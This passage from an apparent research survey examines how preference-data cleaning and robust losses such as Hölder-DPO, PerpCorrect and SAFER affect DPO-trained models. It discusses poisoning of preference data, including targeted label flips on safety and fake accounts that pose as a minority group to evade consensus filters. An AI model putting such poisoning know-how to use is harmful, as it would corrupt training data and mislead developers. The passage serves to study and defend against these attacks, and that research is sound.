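Dr. DPO's average accuracy was about two points below plain DPO's on the Qwen model and more than four points below on LLaMA, so its near-zero performance loss on clean SHP data isn't general. WDPO lost less on LLaMA and raised the worst group's accuracy on Qwen by six points, which is closer to what it was designed to do. Full TPO matched or beat plain DPO, but the flip experiments used a version with only the label component, which scored 85.6% on Qwen, a loss of 1.2 points. The four methods scored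 nearly the same on the general benchmarks.

### How well Hölder-DPO does on language models

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on larger models, but only with randomly flipped labels. In the hardest setting, they flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

| Training loss | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
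| Plain DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO gained about five points over plain DPO on both models. The rDPO results are surprising because rDPO is meant to correct random flips. Its high variance at 40% noise may have cancelled out the benefit.

The tests on smaller models included clean data. Fujisawa and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2 on Golden HH, a curated dataset in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality ones. Hölder-DPO consistently had the highest win rate at noise levels from 0% to 40%, so these tests showed no loss of utility on clean data. The method also identified the flipped labels almost perfectly. But GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers, which probably makes it unusually easy for a model to learn which label is right.

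The film-review experiment also left out difficult pairs. The researchers had GPT-2-large continue reviews, scored the results with a sentiment classifier, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Hölder-DPO estimated the share of flipped labels accurately up to 20% but underestimated it beyond that. With 40% flipped and $\gamma = 2$, the estimate was 24%. Of the pairs it flagged, 93% had flipped labels, so it found about 55% of the flips and wrongly flagged about 3% of the honest pairs. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 brought the estimate to 41% and the detection rate to about 86%, but it also flagged about 11% of the honest pairs. The average reward rose only from 0.942 to 0.956.

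Those false positives occurred in data without close comparisons. Ordinary preference data has many close comparisons, and a correct label on a difficult pair can contradict a model's prediction just as a flipped label does. A developer can't tell from the training loss alone which kind of label the method is ignoring. Fujisawa and colleagues also didn't test flips that an attacker had chosen to support one another. Dr. DPO, which has a very similar loss, did worst in that situation, so Hölder-DPO's results on random noise are weak evidence that it would resist a targeted attack.

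## Does cleaning ordinary preference data improve or weaken the trained model?

In the attacks and noise tests described so far, researchers corrupted the data on purpose. Developers also filter data that nobody has attacked, because they suspect that much of it is poor. The model improves if the filter mostly removes bad pairs, which makes the utility loss on clean data negative, and gets worse if the filter mostly removes good ones. Both outcomes occur, sometimes with the same filter on different datasets.

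### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on their benchmark PrefCleanBench, which covers four public datasets: Anthropic-HH (160,800 training pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), UltraFeedback (54,825) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). For each combination of method and dataset, they trained Llama3-8B to imitate the preferred responses, ran DPO, and compared the result with the same model trained on the uncleaned data.

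Eight of the methods use other models to check the labels. The first filter flags a pair if GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher. Two more filters use six public reward models, and flag a pair if at least four of them, or all six, score the rejected response higher. The fourth uses eight reward models trained on the dataset itself, and flags the pairs with the lowest average gap between the two scores. For each filter, Yeh and Li tested both removing the flagged pairs and flipping their labels.

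The other five use rules of thumb about data quality. Two tag prompts by meaning and keep the 6,000 with the most tags or the most varied tags. The other three use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, to estimate how much the prompt helps predict the response. One of these removes pairs based on the preferred response's score. The other two remove or flip pairs based on the difference between the two responses' scores.

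The table gives the average reward of the trained models' answers, according to a reward model that took no part in the cleaning.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Single LLM judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| Single LLM judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
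| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| All six reward models, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| All six reward models, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority of six, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
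| Keep diverse prompts | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| Difficulty, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of the 52 combinations. Removal by majority vote was the only method that raised it on all four datasets, with the largest gain on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 6.318 to 8.478. Removal by a single LLM judge helped on three datasets but lowered the reward on HelpSteer2 from 6.509 to 5.657.

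Unanimous voting gave a strange result on PKU-SafeRLHF. The unanimous filter removes only the pairs that all six models vote against, and the majority filter removes all of those pairs too. Yet removing the smaller set cut the average reward to 3.273, while removing the larger set produced the best score in the table. Both variants of the vote that flip labels instead of removing pairs also ended near 3.2, so one unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the result. The cause is unclear, but removing only the pairs with the strongest evidence against them evidently isn't always safer.

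Yeh and Li also report a win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the cleaned model's answer at least as highly as the uncleaned model's. Cleaning looks much better on this measure, with 45 of the 52 combinations above 50%. But the rate counts ties as successes, so if the models tied on 20% of prompts and split the rest evenly, it would be 60%. With 200 prompts, chance can also move the rate by about seven points either way. Unanimous removal on PKU-SafeRLHF had a win-tie rate of 52.5%, even though it nearly halved the average reward.

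The two methods that keep only 6,000 prompts raised the reward on Anthropic-HH, where they discard nearly all of the data. Perhaps most of that dataset is redundant. The model may also have benefited from less training, since a single pass through a much smaller dataset takes far fewer steps and changes the model less.

### Why removing usually beat flipping

Yeh and Li compared removing flagged pairs with flipping their labels, using five methods of flagging. Removal gave a higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

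Removal by majority vote beat both keeping and flipping the flagged labels on all four datasets, which a simple count of labels would not predict. Suppose a filter flags 100 comparisons between the same two responses. If 60 of the labels are wrong, keeping them gives the worse response a lead of 20, removing them leaves no lead, and flipping them gives the better response a lead of 20. If only 40 are wrong, keeping is best and flipping is worst. Removal comes second in both cases, so its advantage on the datasets probably means that many of the flagged pairs were harmful whichever response was labeled better.

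That fits what Yeh and Li found when they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Models tend to answer these with generic or invented text, and flipping the label doesn't improve either answer. Some flagged pairs also had correct labels, and flipping those labels made them wrong.

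The training procedure probably adds to the difference. The model first learns to imitate the preferred responses, so when both answers in a pair are bad, flipping the pair only changes which bad answer it imitates, while removing the pair means it imitates neither.

Flipping did better than removal on Anthropic-HH when all six reward models agreed, scoring 6.842 against 6.278. A unanimous vote is more likely to indicate a real labelling error, which is the only defect flipping can fix.

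Yeh and Li's explanation of why a committee beats a single judge is less convincing. They read 100 Anthropic-HH pairs on which GPT-4o and the majority vote disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and so keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But removal takes at least four votes out of six. If each model guessed independently, the committee would remove only 34% of these pairs, fewer than the single judge. The committee may do better because one model's mistakes have less effect on the result.

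### How much data to remove

Two of the removal methods require the developer to choose how much data to discard. Yeh and Li tried four amounts and concluded that the best is between 20% and 30%. The table gives the average reward, with the win-tie rate in brackets.

| Dataset and method | None | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic-HH, reward gap | 6.001 | 6.143 (57.0%) | 5.931 (66.5%) | 6.333 (68.0%) | 6.057 (66.0%) |
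| Anthropic-HH, difficulty gap | 6.001 | 6.060 (62.0%) | 5.784 (66.0%) | 5.817 (73.0%) | 5.798 (66.0%) |
| UltraFeedback, reward gap | 4.109 | 3.992 (58.0%) | 3.889 (68.0%) | 3.842 (61.5%) | 3.731 (62.0%) |
| UltraFeedback, difficulty gap | 4.109 | 4.165 (62.5%) | 3.719 (62.5%) | 3.708 (65.0%) | 3.992 (69.0%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reward gap | 6.318 | 5.998 (65.0%) | 6.482 (66.5%) | 5.884 (67.0%) | 5.870 (70.5%) |
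| PKU-SafeRLHF, difficulty gap | 6.318 | 7.105 (77.0%) | 6.322 (68.5%) | 6.929 (68.0%) | 6.719 (75.0%) |
| HelpSteer2, reward gap | 6.509 | 5.657 (46.0%) | 6.534 (63.5%) | 6.401 (60.0%) | 6.544 (61.5%) |
| HelpSteer2, difficulty gap | 6.509 | 5.814 (49.5%) | 6.561 (64.5%) | 6.750 (65.0%) | 6.705 (62.0%) |

These results are not good evidence that one amount is best in general. Across eight rows and two measures, eight of the 16 best results are at 20% or 30%, which is the average number expected from picking among the four amounts at random. By average reward, half of the rows do best at 10%. The best amount is the same by both measures in only three rows.

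Removing 20% of HelpSteer2 pairs by reward gap instead of 10% discards fewer than 900 additional pairs, yet the average reward rises from 5.657 to 6.534. Such a large change from so little data suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. The clearest pattern is on UltraFeedback, where every further cut by reward gap lowered the average reward.

The earlier table also makes the methods that need a removal rate look better than they would in practice, because Yeh and Li report them at whichever of the four rates worked best. A developer would have to pick the rate beforehand or do several training runs.

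### Other judges, models and training methods

Yeh and Li point out that without verified labels, nobody can count how many bad pairs a filter caught or how many good ones it discarded. They also added no poisoned data, so a high score in the benchmark doesn't show that a filter would stop an attacker. Similar filters did badly in the detection tests described earlier.

The judges used for cleaning and for scoring may also share biases. A filter built from reward models keeps pairs that reward models score as correctly labelled, and training on those pairs could raise the average reward even if people don't like the answers better. To check this, Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. Under one, removal by majority vote still helped on all four datasets. Under the other, it scored slightly below no cleaning on UltraFeedback (0.560 against 0.563), where none of the 13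 methods improved the score. This second model has the same design as one of the six voters, so it isn't a fully independent check.

GPT-4o is also used both as the single judge for cleaning the data and as the judge of the win-tie rate. That doesn't seem to have helped its results much, since the model trained after removal by GPT-4o had a win-tie rate of only 49% on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o on 50 comparisons between the majority-vote model and the model trained on uncleaned data, but all 50 came from Anthropic-HH.

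With four other base models of one to seven billion parameters, the benefit of majority-vote removal depended on the dataset. The average reward rose for all four models on both Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The gains were more consistent across training methods. With Llama3-8B and seven alternatives to DPO, majority-vote removal raised the average reward in 26 of 28 cases, though in one of the exceptions it fell from 6.920 to 4.305.

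One of those alternatives was rDPO, the loss that corrects for an assumed flip rate. On uncleaned data, it scored below plain DPO on all four datasets (e.g. 4.240 against 6.001 on Anthropic-HH). Even after majority-vote cleaning, it scored lower than plain DPO did without cleaning. Yang and colleagues didn't include rDPO in their test without an attack.

### An audit of open DPO datasets

Benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge avoid some of the circularity because they have correct answers. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 14 of them to audit five open DPO datasets. It first scored every pair with a reward model, and the scores matched only 70–80% of the labels in four of the datasets. The exception was a coding dataset, where one response often contains a deliberately inserted bug.

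A reward model's disagreement with a label doesn't prove that the label is wrong. The UltraFeedback paper reports that people agreed with its dataset's labels only 59–68% of the time. The reward model used for the audit was also trained on UltraFeedback, and the largest dataset, TuluDPO, includes some of the same data, so the model's scores aren't independent of the labels it checked.

Removing the pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the label nevertheless raised the average benchmark score in all ten tests.

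| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, all pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, filtered | Qwen-2.5-7B, all pairs | Qwen-2.5-7B, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Filtering raises scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is considerable compared with what preference training itself adds. Llama scored 50.09 before preference training, and DPO on HelpSteer2 added only 0.35 points with all the pairs and 1.27 with the filtered ones. However, benchmark scores are a narrow measure of utility and don't show whether people prefer the model's tone or its judgement about sensitive requests.

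On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, Djuhera and colleagues tested a stricter filter that kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gaps. It lowered the average score by 1.08 points on Llama and 0.67 on Qwen, whereas removing only the pairs ranked in the wrong order raised it by 0.72 and 0.37. The stricter filter discarded close comparisons along with the mistakes, and removed much more data.

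The researchers then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. Their first version kept pairs with good prompts, preferred responses with fairly high rewards, and labels that the reward model agreed with. Llama and Qwen scored slightly higher when trained on it than on TuluDPO, but two of six other models scored lower. This version had lost many information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Adding 17,000 pairs, mainly in mathematics and coding, raised Llama's average from 54.16 to 55.36. Adding another 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, with prompts of only average quality, raised it to 56.04. So the quality filter had excluded pairs that were useful to the model.

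The final dataset is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and all eight models scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher when trained on it. Part of that advantage may be specific to these benchmarks, since Djuhera and colleagues revised the recipe after seeing where the first version scored badly. No single filter was enough. Llama scored 51.74 when trained on the mixture with only the label-order check, compared with 53.96 on unfiltered TuluDPO, and its score on one mathematics test was 13.82 instead of 22.66. The same check had improved results when applied to TuluDPO alone, which suggests the balance of subjects matters at least as much as the labels.

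### Repairing labels with a few trusted pairs

Flipping works much better when wrong labels are the main defect and the developer has a few labels to trust. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, introduced PerpCorrect, which needs about 50 pairs with verified labels. It first trains a spare copy of the model on those pairs. For every pair in the main dataset, it then computes

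$$\log \text{PPL}(x, y_w) - \log \text{PPL}(x, y_l)$$

where PPL is the perplexity of the prompt and response together. A model that has learned the right preferences should give the better response a lower perplexity, so a high value suggests a flipped label.

PerpCorrect fits two bell curves to these values, one for intact labels and one for flipped labels. The curves overlap heavily at first. To separate them, PerpCorrect takes the most clear-cut pairs from both ends, reverses the labels of the suspected flips, and adds these pairs to the spare model's training data, repeating the process over several rounds. Finally, it flips the labels of the pairs on the suspect side of the point where the curves cross.

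The table shows what Kong and colleagues call reward accuracy, measured on held-out pairs after they randomly flipped some of the training labels.

| Dataset and model | Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden HH, Llama2-7B | Plain DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| Golden HH, Llama2-7B | rDPO | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
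| Golden HH, Llama2-7B | PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| OASST1, phi-2 | Plain DPO | 66.9% | 62.6% | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| OASST1, phi-2 | rDPO | 64.0% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 45.2% |
| OASST1, phi-2 | PerpCorrect, then DPO | 71.3% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

These large improvements required little checking. At 40% noise on Golden HH, 10 verified pairs gave an accuracy of 81.4%, 50 gave 95.4% and 200 gave 96.0%. The main drawback is the extra computation, as the whole process took about 24 hours instead of 12.

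Every test flipped at least 10% of the labels, so the loss of accuracy on data without added noise is unknown. There are hints of a loss. Combining PerpCorrect with rDPO lowered accuracy by 0.7 points at 10% noise and 0.2 points at 20%, although differences this small could be chance. Random flips are also the easiest case for a method that assumes the only defect is a swapped label. Such a method would not help with the vague prompts that Yeh and Li found in HelpSteer2, and 50 trusted pairs are unlikely to include the narrow subject an attacker chose.

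### Removing pairs by their effect on safety

A developer who cares most about one quality can look for the preference pairs that train it badly. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for safety in *SAFER*. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs, then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Of the 16,384 features, they kept 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected responses and that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. One of the 32 responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

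SAFER measures how strongly each response activates the safe features relative to the unsafe ones. It scores each pair by how much higher this measure is for the preferred response than for the rejected one, then removes the pairs with the lowest scores. The table compares this with random removal, using the reward models' accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test for reward models.

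| Reward model | Pairs removed | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | By SAFER score | 92.30 | 93.06 | 94.20 | 93.33 | 93.38 | 93.42 |
| 1 billion parameters | At random | 92.30 | 92.57 | 92.97 | 92.03 | 92.84 | 91.22 |
| 3 billion parameters | By SAFER score | 94.86 | 95.41 | 96.46 | 95.56 | 95.95 | 95.76 |
| 3 billion parameters | At random | 94.86 | 94.59 | 94.32 | 94.73 | 94.73 | 94.05 |

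Removing 4% of the data worked best for both models, adding 1.9 and 1.6 points, and their scores on ordinary chat also rose slightly. But removing a random 4% added 0.7 points on the smaller model, so part of its gain may be noise. For the larger model at 8% removal, Shi and colleagues report both 95.95 and 94.83, and the lower figure would mean no improvement. They didn't train a language model on the cleaned rewards.

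The possible gain from cleaning is small compared with the damage that bad labels in the same dataset can do. When Shi and colleagues flipped 0.5% of the labels in a targeted attack on safety, the smaller model's safety score fell from 92.30 to 83.11, while its chat score stayed within 0.3 points of the original. Flipping the same share at random lowered neither score.

Shi and colleagues attribute the decline beyond 4% to the loss of rare boundary cases, unusual comparisons that help a reward model generalise. Their data can't confirm this explanation, because the decline is under one point on both models and smaller than the variation between the random removals on the 1-billion-parameter model. But the explanation is consistent with the audit, in which restoring 3,000 pairs that had failed a quality filter improved the trained model.

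## Which honest preferences does a filter remove?

A filter is most likely to remove honest pairs that record a minority view, compare two nearly equal responses, or cover a rare situation. Suppose a dataset has 30,000 honest pairs, 300 of which concern unusual requests that a model should refuse. If a filter removes 180 of those and 1,320 of the others, its overall false-positive rate is 5%, but the rate is 60% for the refusals and 4.4% for everything else. Accuracy averaged over all subjects would barely fall.

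### How removing dissent strengthens a preference

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 70 prefer A. The reward gap is then ln(70/30), or 0.85. If a filter removes half of the 30 dissenting labels, the gap rises to ln(70/15), or 1.54, as if 82% of people preferred A. If it removes all 30, no finite gap fits the data, and training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it.

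| What happens to the labels | For A | For B | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep all | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| Remove 20 at random (average result) | 56 | 24 | 0.85 |
| Remove half of the dissenting labels | 70 | 15 | 1.54 |
| Flip half of the dissenting labels | 85 | 15 | 1.73 |
| Remove all dissenting labels | 70 | 0 | Unbounded |

RLHF can amplify the change. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained model chooses A over B 84% of the time with all the labels, and 96% of the time after the filter removes half of the labels for B. This increase corrects the model if the 30 labels for B were flipped, but distorts it if they were honest opinions.

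Some robust methods are designed to drop the labels that fit worst. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits a reward model to the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels that gives the highest likelihood. With $\varepsilon$ at 15%, the method would drop 15 labels from this example, all for B, because those fit worst.

Trim-K, by contrast, ignores the labels, so all 100 pairs have the same score. It keeps or removes them all, unless the cutoff happens to fall among them. It doesn't favour the majority within a comparison, but it can delete the whole comparison, and the model must then infer the preference from other pairs.

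### How often honest annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree even when nobody has attacked the data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual annotators' labels from two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. Annotators preferred different responses, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs (four annotators each) and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs (three to five each). In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

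The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of both. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text, and an annotator who chose at random between a long and a short answer would also appear to disagree about length.

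The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the cleaning experiments on it started from data that already had some of the disagreement removed.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't express a preference. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as having no real preference behind them, including one annotator's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". Another 14 were judgements people seemed to form on the spot, such as two ratings of a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. The researchers selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't apply to preference data in general.

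Both findings can be true, since a person may have a lasting preference for short answers and no opinion about greetings. A developer should keep disagreement that comes from lasting preferences but can safely discard disagreement that comes from having no opinion.

Discarding inconsistent annotators can also favour stricter views of harm. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and made the average judgement stricter. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question whether such a filter improves the trained model.

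### What reward models learn from contested pairs

A reward model should give two responses similar scores when people are divided over them. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models don't do this. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, rated the chosen response an average of 1.57 points higher when annotators agreed and 1.34 points higher when they strongly disagreed.

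This makes it hard for a filter to spare contested pairs. When Zhang and colleagues used a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement, their Bradley–Terry models had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label didn't help. Models that predict a range of opinions for each response did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, and the best of them predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary reward models. Even 0.65 is a weak signal, since the low-reward detector tested on poisoned images had a similar AUROC and missed over 90% of the poison at a 5% false-positive rate.

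Minority groups probably lose more of their labels than average when a general reward model filters the data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) compares a general model's choices with labels from particular cultural groups and keeps only the pairs on which the two disagree, about a third to a half of the groups' data. An ordinary reward-model filter would discard those pairs. In the audit of open DPO datasets, a reward model disagreed with 20–30% of the labels in most datasets. The models and data differ, so this is only a rough sign that minority groups' labels are more likely to be removed.

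### Close comparisons

Several kinds of filter can remove close comparisons. A reward-gap filter does so when it keeps only the pairs with the largest gaps. A second-opinion filter removes many because the judge usually picks a side even when people disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, the language-model judge declared a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which annotators agreed.

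The labels on close comparisons are also less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 comparisons twice, in separate sessions. If they had called one side much better the first time, they chose it again 73.9% of the time. If they had called it slightly better, they chose it again 58.6% of the time. With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance.

A repeat rate of 58.6% looks hardly better than a coin toss, but it can hide a fairly clear preference. Suppose a person chooses the response they usually prefer with probability $p$, independently each time. Ignoring ties, the chance of choosing the same side twice is

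$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If annotators choose their favourite response with probability $p$, two independent labels agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.586 when $p$ is about 0.71. So labels that people reverse 41% of the time could come from annotators who choose their favourite 71% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.9. A developer who discarded these labels as noise would lose that information about the annotators' preferences.

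Because of the low repeat rate, the researchers used only the "much better" comparisons to test models. This makes the test cleaner, but it can't detect whether a filter has harmed a model's judgement of close cases.

### Contested refusals

Refusals are a small part of most preference data, and people often disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues found that safety-related refusals were involved in 16% of the MultiPref disagreements they read. In some, annotators disagreed about whether a refusal was better than an answer, and in others, about which of two refusals was better.

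A judge can favor one side in these cases. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, and called the rest ties. If a developer started with equal numbers of labels for complying and refusing, and removed every label that the judge's choice contradicted, the filter would remove 68% of the labels for refusing but only 18% of those for complying. Of the remaining labels, 72% would favor complying.

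The result would depend on the judge and its instructions, and a judge told to prioritise safety might have the opposite bias. Either way, the developer wouldn't detect the shift by counting the pairs removed.

Other filters may remove unusual refusals for different reasons. A filter that drops high-loss pairs may do so because a reward model trained mostly on ordinary requests may score the helpful answer higher, which gives a correct label for refusing a high loss. Trim-K may remove the pair because a refusal and a full answer have very different features. Either filter could do this even if every annotator agreed that the model should refuse.

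### Who bears the loss

There is little direct evidence about which honest preferences filters remove. Yang and colleagues report how many honest pairs Trim-K removed under the targeted attack, but not whose preferences those pairs recorded. The cleaning benchmark and the audit measure average results, which could improve even if a filter removed one group's preferences. Many public datasets combine annotators' labels before release, so outside researchers can't count how many of each annotator's labels a filter removes.

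Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographics, political views and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency, so a filter for inconsistency may not remove mainly one demographic group's preferences. The finding doesn't apply to filters based on agreement with the majority, since people can consistently disagree with the majority.

### Defences that rely on consensus

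Several defences use agreement as evidence of honesty. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers a "true" label for each pair, and gives more weight to pairs with high consensus. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models check each other's choice of training data. The method raised RewardBench scores by up to 9.94 points with 40% noise.

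In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat corrupted labels as rare outliers. They list personal bias and ambiguous context among the causes of bad labels, but a developer might well call the first minority taste and the second a close comparison. Their method gives each label an adjustable offset and penalises the offset's size, which in effect caps how strongly any one label can influence training. With a cap of 0.5, the 70% preference for A in the earlier example would become 79%.

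If a filter weights annotators by reliability, their minority views on some topics can also reduce their influence on other topics. In a common version, an annotator who matches the consensus with probability $p$ gets a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Someone who matches it 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and someone who matches it 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4. If sincere minority views on several topics lower a person's match rate from 90% to 60%, their labels would count about a fifth as much, even on topics where their opinion is ordinary.

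An annotator who calls two responses tied can also get a lower score. Among the expert judges of aesthetic quality in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), those who reported more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. But some of those judges may have been more candid about close comparisons.

Consensus defences work only if honest annotators outnumber the attackers or are more consistent. *COBRA*, which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on consistency. According to its product page, it sorts sources of feedback into trusted and suspicious cohorts, gives more weight to trusted feedback when it converges, and follows the cohort with the lower variance when conditions become unstable. The page advertises 73% accuracy under corrupted feedback, up from 48% without protection, but this promotional figure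 doesn't measure the effect on honest minorities.

Low variance is a doubtful sign of honesty. If we code a label for A as 1 and B as 0, the 100 honest annotators have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, while a group of attackers who all choose B has a variance of zero. *COBRA* also uses "trusted anchors" to keep the decision stable, and its defense against a coordinated group would depend heavily on them.

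A narrow attack can also turn the honest majority's preference into the minority one on the question it targets. In the earlier example, 21 flipped labels left A behind, 49 to 51. A filter that followed the consensus on that question would remove the 49 remaining labels for A, all of them honest.

### Modelling each group separately

Other researchers preserve disagreement instead of averaging preferences. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as making disagreement part of the alignment target, and argues that any such method must state whose preferences define success. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a "jury" of reward models, each fitted to one person's preferences, ranks the candidate responses. The developer can choose the jury so that every large enough group has guaranteed influence on the ranking.

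That protects the 30 annotators who prefer B, but attackers could claim the same protection by posing as a group. Suppose 95 honest annotators value A at 1 and B at 0, and five fake accounts report the reverse. A rule that maximises average satisfaction always chooses A. A rule that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group chooses each response half the time, so 5% of the accounts control half of the answers. If the five were sincere, this would be exactly what the rule is for. (MaxMin-RLHF, a published method with this aim, can reward people for misreporting their preferences, as Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove.)

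A guarantee that covers only groups above a certain size is harder to exploit, because attackers must control enough accounts to qualify. But it also excludes sincere groups below that size.

Splitting the data by group also makes each part easier to poison. If a minority supplies 500 of 50,000 pairs, 100 injected pairs make up only 0.2% of the combined dataset but 17% of that group's data. The damage may stay within that group's model, where a developer can inspect it or withdraw the model without retraining the others. But it would then harm the minority that the separate model was supposed to serve.

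There is a reasonable case for limiting what any group can ask for, even if its members are sincere. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that existing ways of collecting preferences miss some of them, but it doesn't recommend steering models towards every preference. A developer can refuse to train a model to give dangerous instructions without deciding whether the people asking for them are attackers. That approach doesn't work for a slanted view of a company or a politician, which may be harmless as one person's opinion but harmful when a hundred fake accounts submit it.

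### What could separate dissent from poison

Wu and colleagues point out that even people who screen preference labels by hand can't reliably identify poisoned ones. Distinguishing poisoned labels from honest dissent therefore requires information about where a label came from or how the annotator reached it.

Account histories can help distinguish honest dissent from poisoning. Thirty dissenting labels are more suspicious if they come from accounts created on the same day than from people recruited separately over a year. This evidence is weaker against an attacker who pays established annotators.

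Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions, rewording them, changing the order of the responses, and checking whether answers to related questions are consistent. These tests can identify people who have no opinion or aren't paying attention. They are less useful against an attacker, who can follow a script and give the same answer every time. Comparing answers to related questions may help more, because an attacker who targets one company may answer like everybody else on similar subjects.

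The way annotators read may also help a developer recognise a difficult comparison and keep it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other re-read more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more. The study didn't test attackers, and a paid annotator could read both responses carefully before choosing the wrong one.

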